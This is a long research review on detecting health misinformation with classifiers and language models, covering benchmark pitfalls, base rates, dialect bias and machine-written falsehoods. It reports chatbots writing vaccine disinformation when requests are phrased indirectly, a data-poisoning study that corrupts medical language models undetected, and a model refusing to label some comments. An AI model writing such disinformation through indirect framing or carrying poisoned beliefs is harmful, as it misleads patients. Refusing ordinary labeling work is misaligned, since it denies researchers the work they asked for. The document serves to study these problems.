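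The other designs have thresholds too. In matching, the threshold is the similarity above which a post counts as mentioning a myth. Lowering it finds more rephrased versions of the myth but also more irrelevant posts. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" has an implicit threshold, which depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's training. On the WhatsApp messages, GPT-5.1 flagged much more readily than logistic regression did. The counts below come from applying the average rates in dos Santos and colleagues' paper to all 950 messages.

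| Detector | Misinformation caught (of 286) | Harmless messages flagged (of 664) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 202 | About 82 |
| GPT-5.1 with eight examples | About 267 | About 173 |

A developer who wants fewer wrong flags from logistic regression can raise the threshold. GPT-5.1 is harder to adjust. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, including "0" and "1", but OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities for its newest models, so Wang and colleagues used the older GPT-4o when they needed them. Without them, a developer has to reword the prompt and test the result.

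Searching for evidence is slow, so it makes sense to have a faster detector choose which posts to check. If logistic regression screened the WhatsApp archive and flagged 30% of the messages, as it did in the test, EvoNote would have about 24,000 left to check and could finish in a month instead of 105 days. A lower threshold would miss fewer false claims but send EvoNote more messages. At GPT-5.1's flagging rate, the work would take about seven weeks.

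## How accurate are detectors, and what does a high score hide?

Researchers report results on human-written text ranging from 98% accuracy on COVID-19 posts to little better than guessing on Reddit comments. Differences between the tests seem to explain at least as much of that range as differences between the models. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a program that flags everything, or nothing, would score on the same texts.

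### Vaccine messages on WhatsApp

Dos Santos and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 20 combinations of model and method on the 950 Brazilian WhatsApp messages that four doctors had labelled. They trained classifiers on four fifths of the messages and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until they had tested every message, and repeated this process eight times. The large language models got no extra training, only eight labelled examples in the prompt.

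Their main measure is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for misinformation and for everything else. The table adds scores for an average doctor and for a program that never flags anything, both of which can be calculated from the doctors' votes.

| Detector | Type | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | Human | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression on vectors from Qwen (8B) | Classifier | 0.791 |
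| Small neural network on the same vectors | Classifier | 0.789 |
| GPT-5.1 | Large language model | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.2 | Large language model | 0.780 |
| Logistic regression on vectors from BERTimbau | Classifier | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large language model | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Large language model | 0.734 |
| BERTimbau | Fine-tuned small model | 0.712 |
| BioBERTpt | Fine-tuned small model | 0.634 |
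| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned small model | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Large language model | 0.503 |
| Program that never flags anything | None | 0.41 |
| Qwen (30B) | Large language model | 0.383 |

The top four detectors are within 0.011 of each other, and each one's score varied by about 0.025 between runs, so none is clearly the best. Replacing BERTimbau's vectors with Qwen's improved logistic regression more than any change of classifier did near the top of the table. The fine-tuned small models did worse, probably because about 760 training messages are too few for them. BioBERTpt, which learned from Portuguese medical text, scored lower than the general Portuguese model BERTimbau, perhaps because WhatsApp arguments don't read much like medical records.

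Every detector scored well below the doctors, although the doctors' score is slightly inflated. On misinformation alone, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of about 0.74 and logistic regression 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the average doctor. GPT-5.1 reached its score by flagging far more messages than logistic regression did, including harmless ones.

### Higher scores on easier texts

Malek and colleagues report much better results from fine-tuning three older models on two pooled collections of COVID-19 texts. BERT, which Google released in 2018, classified 98% of the test texts correctly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.99. T5 also classified 98% correctly, and GPT-2 95%.

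The test texts came from the same pool as the training texts, though, so the models were never tested on an unfamiliar source. In one of the two collections, the true posts came from official accounts such as those of the WHO and the CDC, so a model can score very well by learning what an official tweet looks like. Researchers still use both collections, including in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026), which treats earlier scores on them as specific to each study because teams clean the texts, define the labels and split the data differently.

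Short, clear statements are also easier to classify than messy posts. *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two chatbots on 82 statements about hemangiomas, which are benign growths of blood vessels, and related conditions. DeepSeek-R1 classified 96% correctly and ChatGPT-4o 91%, a difference of about four statements. Judging whether sunlight makes a hemangioma worse is similar to answering an exam question, which language models do well.

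Cancer posts on Reddit fall somewhere in between. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 21 language models on 390 posts, giving each model zero to five examples. The researchers chose GPT-4o with one example (F1 0.891) and Gemini 3.0 Flash with five (F1 0.893). Both caught 98% of the misinformation, which implies a precision of about 0.82. But the researchers picked these two from 126 combinations of model and number of examples using the same posts on which they report the scores, so some of the winners' lead may be luck.

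### Believing a claim, correcting it or joking about it

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell people who believe a claim from people who reject it, using 900 Reddit comments about three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. The claims were that a billionaire couple owns almost all of California's water, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that a deported man's tattoos proved he was in a gang. For each claim, the researchers chose 100 comments that expressed belief in it, 100 that corrected it and 100 that did neither. Guessing randomly among the three groups would get a macro-F1 of about 0.33.

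| Model | Macro-F1 | F1 for comments that believe the claim |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, zero-shot | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 (70B), zero-shot | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero-shot | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Sonnet is a more capable model than Haiku but scored lower, with an F1 of 0.17. Lee and colleagues blame its safety training, which they think makes it reluctant to say a comment "spreads misinformation" without strong evidence. Sonnet also refused to label five of the 900 comments, so the researchers had to use an older version for those. The refusals do look like an effect of safety training, but five comments are too few to explain the low score.

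The wording of the labels probably explains more. For the bleach claim, the researchers counted ridicule and political humour as belief, so a joke like "doctor's orders, pass the Clorox" would count as believing the claim. A careful reader might well disagree. When they replaced the general labels with specific ones, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim, Sonnet's F1 for comments expressing belief in that claim rose to 0.72.

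The specific labels also made Sonnet the best zero-shot model on all three claims, with a macro-F1 of 0.65 for water, 0.52 for bleach and 0.54 for the tattoos. RoBERTa, trained on about 200 labelled comments per claim, scored 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56, so its lead is much smaller than the first table suggests.

Sonnet's scores differed by 0.13 between topics on the same task, and Haiku's by 0.18. With the specific labels, health was the hardest topic for nearly every model, but with the general labels, Sonnet and Gemini did best on health. These results are good evidence that a model's score on one claim is a poor guide to its score on the next. They aren't evidence that health misinformation in general is harder to detect, partly because each topic consisted of one claim.

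### Models against student annotators

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) compared four OpenAI models with people on posts from X, some of them medical. GPT-4 Turbo was the best model, with 67.2% accuracy and an F1 of 0.78. A panel of 18 people, chosen from 25 University of Bristol students, had 70.1% accuracy and an F1 of 0.81. The researchers conclude that people still do better and should handle the hard cases.

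The published figures don't really support a ranking. The precision and recall of all four models are consistent with a test of 61 posts, 44 of them (72%) misinformation, although the article puts the share at 88%. A program that flagged all 61 posts would have an accuracy of 72.1% and an F1 of 0.84, beating both GPT-4 Turbo and the students. If the share really was 88%, flagging everything would do better still. In one of the article's tables, GPT-4 Turbo scores 72.1% when it reasons step by step, the same as flagging all 61 posts would.

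With 61 posts, the margin of error around GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy is about 12 points either way, so a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison also favours the humans, because the researchers chose the panel partly for its members' agreement with the reference labels and then scored it against those labels.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the overall scores. The models missed a post that recommended raw vegetable juice for serious illness, apparently because it read like a personal story. The students noticed that the post might discourage someone from getting proper treatment.

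### Single claims and whole videos

Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, tested models on what a pregnant woman might find on TikTok. They typed 56 questions about pregnancy and the months around it into TikTok's search, took the top six videos for each, and had clinicians mark the medical statements in the transcripts. About 30% of the 409 statements were inaccurate, and about 40% of the 336 videos contained something inaccurate.

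The researchers then asked models to check either one statement or a whole video for any inaccuracy. The models did about 15% worse on whole videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 84.2% accuracy on whole videos, compared with about 59% for a program that calls every video accurate. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open model, did no better than GPT-4o mini or the general-purpose Qwen models.

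The gap matters because test sets of single claims don't test whether a detector can find the claim. A parent who shares a three-minute video with a chatbot and asks "is this right?" needs the chatbot to find the claim as well as check it.

Balloli and colleagues also asked whether inaccurate statements were harmful. In their example, the claim that eating vegetables makes a baby smarter is wrong but would hurt nobody, while a "fertility cocktail" might. Most models were better at spotting harm than inaccuracy. Safety filters made a different kind of error, as when OpenAI's moderation model classed "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence.

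By December 2026, newer models had replaced most of the commercial ones in these tests. OpenAI had moved from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to its GPT-6 models, and Google from Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 to Gemini 4. Anthropic had stronger public models than Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The newer models would probably score higher, particularly on irony and obscure medical facts, although GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1 on the WhatsApp messages. Better models also can't do much about labels on which doctors disagree.

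### The same detector on a million posts

Most of these test sets contain far more misinformation than a real platform does. Suppose a detector catches 95% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If b is the base rate, its precision is

precision = 0.95 × b / (0.95 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

The table shows results per million posts. The 30% row resembles the WhatsApp test set. The 0.3% row uses Allen, Watts and Rand's measurement of the share of Facebook views of vaccine links that went to flagged misinformation. The middle row comes from a hand check of YouTube comments, described below.

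| Base rate | False posts | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300,000 | 285,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 89% |
| 1.7% | 17,000 | 16,150 | 850 | 49,150 | 25% |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 | 49,850 | 5% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. At a base rate of 0.3%, it still catches 95% of the misinformation, but it flags 52,700 posts, of which about one in 18 is misinformation. If a moderator needs a minute for each, reviewing them all takes 110 eight-hour days and finds 2,850 posts containing misinformation. The F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.10.

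Some other summary measures wouldn't show any of this. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random false post a higher score than a random harmless one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier, points out that precision, unlike ROC measures, depends on the base rate.

At a base rate of 0.3%, this detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than three in a thousand harmless posts for half its flags to be right. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged about 260 in a thousand harmless WhatsApp messages. At that base rate, about 1% of its flags would be right, compared with a bit under 2% for logistic regression.

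These last two figures are probably too pessimistic, because the harmless WhatsApp messages were all about vaccines, many were angry, and they came from groups that argue about politics. A recipe or a football result should be much easier to recognize as harmless. Researchers have tested that assumption.

### Comments from before the pandemic

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, checked detectors on old comments without labelling the comments. They fine-tuned BERT on well-known COVID-19 test sets and ran it on a million comments posted on the YouTube channels of American cable news networks before December 12, 2019. Every flag was an error, because the comments were written before COVID-19 existed and could not contain misinformation about it.

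A BERT model trained on CoAID, the collection of news articles and claims from early in the pandemic, had an F1 of 0.91 for misinformation on CoAID's own test items. The same model flagged 62% of the comments from before the pandemic. BERT flagged 18% of those comments when trained on a set of rumours, and 8% and 2% when trained on the other two sets.

CoAID probably did so badly because about three quarters of the items that Yoo and KhudaBukhsh used from it were misinformation, and few of its harmless items resembled YouTube comments. A model trained on it had few examples of what ordinary people write about. When the researchers pooled the test sets, one of the five later comments that the detector rated most likely to be COVID-19 misinformation was a supposed Ronald Reagan quotation about fascism.

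To fix this, Yoo and KhudaBukhsh took just 1,000 of the old comments that the detector had most confidently flagged, added them to the training data as harmless, and retrained it. It then flagged 0.2% of the old comments instead of 14%, and its score on the labelled test items improved. They also read 4,987 comments from the pandemic and found misinformation in 83 of them (1.7%). The retrained detector flagged 1.4% of a million such comments, which is encouraging, although similar rates don't prove that it flagged the right ones.

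BERT is an old model, and a current language model would be very unlikely to make the same mistake about Reagan. The result still shows that a high F1 score can be almost no guide to how a detector handles kinds of harmless posts that were missing from its test set.

Detectors also do worse when the sources change. The BERT model trained on CoAID had an F1 for misinformation of only 0.30 on one collection of tweets and 0.47 on another. In *Yesterday's News* (2024), detectors trained on news articles did especially poorly on publishers and kinds of content they hadn't seen. *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021) compared fifteen models on five collections and found no significant advantage for those given extra training on pandemic text. Word shortcuts like the one in CoAID are also common, and Thibault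 and colleagues flagged twelve collections for them.

### Claims the model already knows

A language model's training data may include the answer to a test question, or the model may find the answer with a search. Neither helps with a rumour on the day it starts. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory until it changed its policy on May 27, 2021. A model tested on that claim today can draw on what people have written since.

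Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much accuracy depends on evidence published after a claim, using AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with web evidence. They removed any evidence that appeared later than the claim or had no usable date. Accuracy was 78.2% with the remaining evidence and 84.4% with all of it. About half of the gap came strictly from later documents, and the rest seems to come from having less evidence. A second set, QuanTemp++, showed almost no gap because few of its documents were published after the claims.

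They also tested for memorised answers by hiding names. Qwen3-14B labelled "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" true with complete confidence, then false with equal confidence once the country and the disease were blanked out. Across 2,554 claims, hiding names cut the share of true claims that the model labelled correctly from 42% to 13%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%. Calling every claim false would also score 68%, so the small drop in accuracy hid how few true claims the model still identified.

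Hiding names is a rough test, because a human couldn't judge the Russian claim without them either. Lu and Setiawan found the opposite pattern in an older model whose training data couldn't have included the outcomes, which makes memory a more likely explanation.

Models tend to do worse on new claims, but the size of the drop varies. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 but only 49% of later ones. In *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese test, accuracy was 6.9% lower on average for claims the models couldn't have seen. The drop may depend on how new the claims really are, since *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could often use facts from before their training ended to settle claims published afterward.

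Memorization can still be useful on a live platform. A detector that has learned that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism can catch the myth when people post it again.

### Dialects and languages

An average can also hide a much higher error rate for one group of people. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts are in a particular dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those but only 3.3% of the others. Its overall rate is still about 5%, as in the table above, but a harmless post in the dialect is about six times as likely to be flagged.

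The evidence that dialect affects misinformation detectors is indirect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares how six models judged the sentiment of the same posts in African American English and in standard American English. Depending on the model, the label changed between dialects for 13% to 48% of the posts that the model had labelled consistently within African American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models which answered a general knowledge question correctly in standard English were 7 to 20 points less accurate when researchers reworded it in African American or Singaporean English. Neither experiment involved misinformation, but a detector has to read a post correctly before it can judge it, so the problem probably affects detectors too.

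A detector's score in English can also hide poor performance in another language. The four best detectors on the Brazilian messages were nearly tied, but Llama 3.2 and Qwen did very badly, even though both are usable in English.

### What a trustworthy evaluation would report

A health department choosing a detector mostly needs to know the detector's recall and the share of harmless posts it flags. From these, the department can work out the precision for any base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, with the uncertainty, because people rarely know the true rate.

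Recall and the false positive rate need different samples. If 0.3% of posts are misinformation, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three such posts, far too few to measure recall, so recall has to be measured on a collection with more misinformation. The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the detector flags, should be measured on a random sample of everything people post on the platform, including posts unrelated to health. That sample has to be large. If the detector flags none of 1,000 harmless posts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, and with 0.3% of posts being misinformation, about half of all flags would be wrong even if the detector caught all the misinformation.

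The evaluation should compare the scores with those of a program that flags everything, a program that flags nothing, and individual people not selected for agreeing with the labels. It should give separate results for each language, dialect and platform, and for claims that arose after the model's training ended. Researchers should choose the prompt on one set of posts and test it on another. They should name the exact model version and the date, as Lee and colleagues do, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot at any time. If it does, the department would have to test again.

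None of the studies of health posts above does all of this. Dos Santos and colleagues do some of it, since they repeated their tests, reported precision and recall for both classes and released every doctor's vote. But they kept only messages that contain a word for vaccines, so their results don't measure how often GPT-5.1 would flag messages on unrelated topics such as football.

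## What changes when language models write the falsehoods?

Researchers have tested detectors almost entirely on posts and messages written by people. A campaigner with a language model can now turn one false claim about a vaccine into thousands of differently worded posts in an afternoon, so detectors have to work on machine-written text too. Companies that run chatbots have to decide what their products will refuse to write, and anyone who trains a new model on web text has to worry about how much of it is false.

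### 60,000 texts by five models

For VaxGuard, Ahmad and colleagues had five language models write 60,000 short texts about COVID-19, HPV and influenza vaccines, half of them misinformation and half accurate. The false texts imitate four kinds of speaker: someone who passes on rumours without checking them, a religious conspiracy theorist, a fearmonger and an opponent of vaccines. The same five models then acted as zero-shot detectors, answering 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else.

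| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Overall" F1 in the article's main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The last column is a mistake. It repeats the article's COVID-19 figures exactly, and those aren't F1 scores either. For GPT-4o on COVID-19, the article gives a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.88, which is impossible because F1 always lies between the other two. The article's column headings seem to be misaligned, since a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 would give an F1 of 0.93. The other columns come from the article's appendix and are probably right.

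According to the abstract, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently did better than the rest, but Llama 3 narrowly beat GPT-4o in both versions of the numbers. Oddly, GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five, came first. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a detector now.

The scores depend heavily on which model wrote the text. On texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, four of the five detectors had an F1 of 1.00. On texts by Mistral, GPT-3.5 fell to 0.87, Llama 3 to 0.69, GPT-4o to 0.63, Phi-3 to 0.54 and Mistral itself to 0.48. (The appendix gives lower figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but these ones fit their overall recall better.)

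Ahmad and colleagues conclude that misinformation from weaker models is harder to detect. Another explanation is that Mistral often failed to write misinformation when told to. Each model wrote texts in pairs, one meant to be accurate and one meant to be false, and the one meant to be false was labeled "misinformation" regardless of its content. If Mistral wrote something harmless there, a detector that correctly answered 0 (not misinformation) would be scored as having missed a case. Mistral's texts also varied far more in length than the others, which suggests that it followed instructions loosely. Mislabeled texts might also explain why scores fell as texts got longer, since many of the longest texts were Mistral's.

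Human reviewers checked a 10% sample of the texts and corrected or removed the bad ones. If 1,000 of Mistral's 6,000 "false" texts were harmless, they would have caught about 100 and left 900 in the test set.

The accurate half of VaxGuard probably makes the task too easy as well, because it consists of information about vaccines rather than true complaints, such as a parent's report of a fever after the MMR shot. A program that flagged any hostility to vaccines might score nearly as well as one that could tell true from false.

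### Are machine-written falsehoods harder to catch?

VaxGuard contains no human-written texts, so it can't be used to answer this question. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a direct comparison in *Synthetic Lies*. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, retell 250 typical pieces of human-written COVID-19 misinformation, each as a news story and as an ordinary post. They then ran the 500 GPT-3 texts and 500 human-written ones through a detector that had won a 2021 competition.

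The detector caught 498 of the 500 human-written texts and 473 of the 500 written by GPT-3, so the share it missed rose from 0.4% to 5.4%, a gap too large to be chance. But all 1,000 texts were supposed to be misinformation, so the reported precision of 1.00 was guaranteed, and a program that flagged every text would have done better than the detector.

Part of the gap may also come from unfamiliar style. The detector had been trained on posts from one of the collections that supplied the human-written misinformation, so any change of style would probably have hurt its performance. The detector that Malek and colleagues trained on both casual and formal texts missed 15 of the same 500 GPT-3 texts instead of 27. This comparison is also imperfect, because their training data came from two of the three collections that Zhou and colleagues had used, and the new detector may well have been trained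 on the originals of some of the stories that GPT-3 was retelling.

Of the 27 misses, 21 mentioned an authority such as a government or the WHO, and 13 mixed facts with the false claim. Many read like calm public health notices. Some may have been accurate, because GPT-3 didn't always write misinformation when told to. One sample "misinformation" post in the paper lists the belief that hot drinks and sunshine neutralise the virus as misinformation, and recommends handwashing and masks.

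GPT-3's false news stories also showed more signs of trustworthiness than human-written ones. Zhou and colleagues compared 60 of them with the human-written originals, using questions that journalists recommend to readers. About 38% of GPT-3's stories included details that made a source look credible, compared with 12% of the originals, and 23% acknowledged other explanations or uncertainty, compared with 2%. One original claimed that doctors say steam through the nose can eradicate the virus. GPT-3's version added a quotation from a named infectious disease specialist at a real American hospital.

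Checking whether an article cites a source therefore works badly on machine-written text unless the reader also looks up the source. This applies even when nobody intends to deceive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reports that when asked to write six reviews of mental health topics, GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 citations.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a bigger gap in a larger comparison, *From Generation to Detection*. They collected nearly 6,000 health news articles written by people, had five models write new ones on the same topics, and asked GPT-4o, among others, whether each article was reliable. On the unreliable articles, GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.334 for those written by people and 0.183 for those written by models. These scores are low partly because the group contains only unreliable articles, so a single mistake reduces the F1 for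 "reliable" to zero and halves the average. The scores correspond to GPT-4o catching about 50% of the unreliable articles by people and about 22% of those by models.

Here too the labels are doubtful. Each machine-written article got the same label as the human article whose summary the model worked from. A model given a short summary of a bad article about vitamin C may well write a sensible one. Five people reviewed the articles for quality, but the paper doesn't describe anyone checking their facts.

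Other research suggests the opposite. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which detectors flagged machine-written fake news more readily than human-written fake news. They also wrongly flagged true news that a language model had paraphrased. In another study it covers, rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets cut detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%.

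These results are compatible if detectors rely partly on style. A detector that associates polished, impersonal writing with fake news will flag too much machine-written text, while one that associates it with official sources will let too much through. In both cases, the score depends more on the text's style than on whether its claims are true.

*MedFabric* (2026) comes closest to removing style as a clue, because it tests whether detectors notice small, word-level fabrications in medical text. Without evidence to consult, no detector had a macro-F1 score much above 60 out of 100, and one built for medicine scored 34. Detectors judged 68% to 91% of the answers correctly when given a passage with the relevant facts, compared with 57% to 60% without one. An irrelevant passage made them worse. For subtle errors, having the relevant facts matters more than the choice of detector.

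*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 participants also could not reliably distinguish news written by any of six language models from news written by people. For health, it matters more whether people notice that content is false, and they seem only slightly worse at this when a model wrote it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises an experiment in which 697 people scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognising those by GPT-3.

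Flagging everything a machine wrote would be a poor way to detect misinformation. The models Zhang and colleagues tested could not reliably tell which articles were machine-written, and even a perfect test of authorship wouldn't show whether a text is true.

### Which chatbots refuse to write it

If chatbots refused to write health disinformation, detectors would have less to catch. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues sent six popular chatbots the same 90 requests for health disinformation (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism, that sunscreen causes cancer and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Thirty requests were direct and sixty were indirect. An answer counted as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as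 fact, without a correction or disclaimer.

| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation after direct requests (of 30) | After indirect requests (of 60) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 | 66 |

Two chatbots produced no disinformation, and the other four produced it in response to at least 60% of the requests. Gemini produced none when asked directly but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect requests, so a test with only direct requests would have given it a perfect score.

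Microsoft's Copilot uses a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different models. Still, the difference between 60 failures and none suggests that much of the protection depends on how a company sets up its product, not only on the underlying model.

Safeguards can also get worse. In a 2023 test by some of the same researchers, Copilot refused every direct request for disinformation. Two years later, it complied with almost half of the same requests. Over that period, ChatGPT and Gemini went from writing some disinformation on direct request to writing none. Claude wrote none in either year.

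A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe. Even if the 90 requests were a random sample of everything people might ask, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Developers could also have learned from the 2023 requests, although there is no evidence that they did. The test was only in English, and companies have since replaced most of these models.

Modi and colleagues didn't measure how often chatbots refuse legitimate requests, because every request in the test deserved a refusal or a correction. A chatbot that refused to discuss vaccines at all would have tied for first place, but it would be a bad chatbot for a nurse who needs a list of common vaccine myths for a leaflet, or for a researcher building a test set. A fairer test would include legitimate requests that mention the same myths and count how many the chatbot wrongly refuses.

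Safeguards have improved overall since 2022, when Zhou and colleagues saw only one notice, suggesting professional advice, while testing requests for misinformation on GPT-3. But a refusal from one tool does little to protect the public if people can use a less restrictive one. Someone refused by ChatGPT in November 2025 could have gone to Meta AI, or downloaded an open model such as Llama 3 or Mistral and run it privately, where no company can monitor its use. Platforms will therefore still need to detect machine-written falsehoods after people post them.

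### False text in the training data

Machine-written falsehoods can also end up in the training text of later models. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, with vaccine misinformation. That is roughly one word in a 300-page book.

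Models trained on the altered text produced 4.8% more harmful content than models trained on the original. A user chatting with such a model probably wouldn't notice this modest increase. The developer probably wouldn't either, because the corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests of medical language models.

The standard tests probably missed the problem because their questions come from across medicine, often in the form of an exam. If 20 of 1,000 questions are about vaccines and the model gets one more of them wrong, its score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, which looks like noise. A test about vaccines alone would be more likely to reveal the damage, so sets of known vaccine myths could help check each new version of a model as well as score detectors.

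Chatbot developers have reason to worry about false health claims in their training data even if nobody plants them there. The web already contains anti-vaccine pages, and some of the articles that Grok or Meta AI will write on request could add to them. It's hard to know how much such text affects commercial chatbots, because their developers filter the data and train the models further, and because the models in the experiment were small by commercial standards.

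Corrupted training data would also weaken detection, because many detectors are language models. A model that had learned false claims about vaccines might fail to flag posts that repeat them, and asking it to check its own answers wouldn't help much.

### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which doesn't learn from the web. The graph is a database of medical facts stored as links between two things, such as "MMR vaccine – prevents – measles". Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and the stated relationship between them, then flags the answer if it can't find the same link in the graph.

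The examples below are simplified. For the fourth, suppose that the graph dates from 2020.

| Sentence in a chatbot's answer | Is the link in the graph? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The MMR vaccine prevents measles" | Yes | Passes, correctly |
| "The MMR vaccine causes autism" | No | Flagged, correctly |
| "The MMR vaccine causes a seizure in one child in ten" | Yes, without the number | Passes, wrongly |
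| "AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine can cause rare blood clots" | No | Flagged, wrongly |
| "Healthy children don't really need all these shots" | There is no specific link to look up | Passes, wrongly |

The method works with any language model and shows which claim failed, so a person can look into it. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where one of the researchers is a neurosurgeon, it runs on consumer hardware and screens answers in near real time.

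In tests it caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 of 0.857, which together imply a precision of about 0.80. For every 100 harmful passages, it would catch 92, miss 8 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones.

A hospital might accept that many false alarms if a doctor reads every flagged answer, but they would be a bigger problem for a public chatbot. Assuming half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one in 100 of a chatbot's answers were harmful, only about 4% of the flags would be right. Most users would learn to ignore the warnings, or the company would switch them off.

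The table also shows two kinds of error that a bigger graph wouldn't fix. Some misleading answers get the medical relationship right but the size of the risk wrong, and arguments about vaccines are often entirely about the size of the risk. Others contain no medical relationship for the software to look up. An answer that tells parents to trust their instincts about a second dose could do as much harm as a false statement about autism, but the check wouldn't detect it.

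Somebody also has to keep the graph up to date, or the check will go on flagging accurate warnings like the one about AstraZeneca's vaccine. But updating too readily can be just as bad. If the maintainers had followed the CDC in November 2025, the check could have stopped flagging the myth that vaccines cause autism.

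## How much of the harm could a detector of falsehoods reach?

Even a detector that caught every false statement about vaccines and never flagged a true one could prevent only the harm that false statements cause. The best estimate of how much harm that is comes from a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, published in Science in May 2024. They looked at vaccine links on Facebook in early 2021 and estimated that the links flagged by fact-checkers accounted for only about 2% of the damage that vaccine links did to Americans' willingness to get vaccinated.

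### Exposure times persuasion

Allen, Watts and Rand define impact as exposure multiplied by persuasive effect. A false post that talks 10% of its 10,000 readers out of a vaccine changes 1,000 minds. A milder story that puts off 1% of its 50 million readers changes 500,000.

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) used Facebook's data to measure exposure and randomised experiments with 18,725 people in total to measure persuasive effect. Participants saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some of them known falsehoods and some from mainstream news, and reported how likely they were to get a COVID-19 vaccine. False claims about the vaccine, such as the one about microchips, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

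Iyer (2024) points out in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that being false was not enough to make a headline persuasive. A separate group of people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the only rating that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms your health. True headlines can suggest this too.

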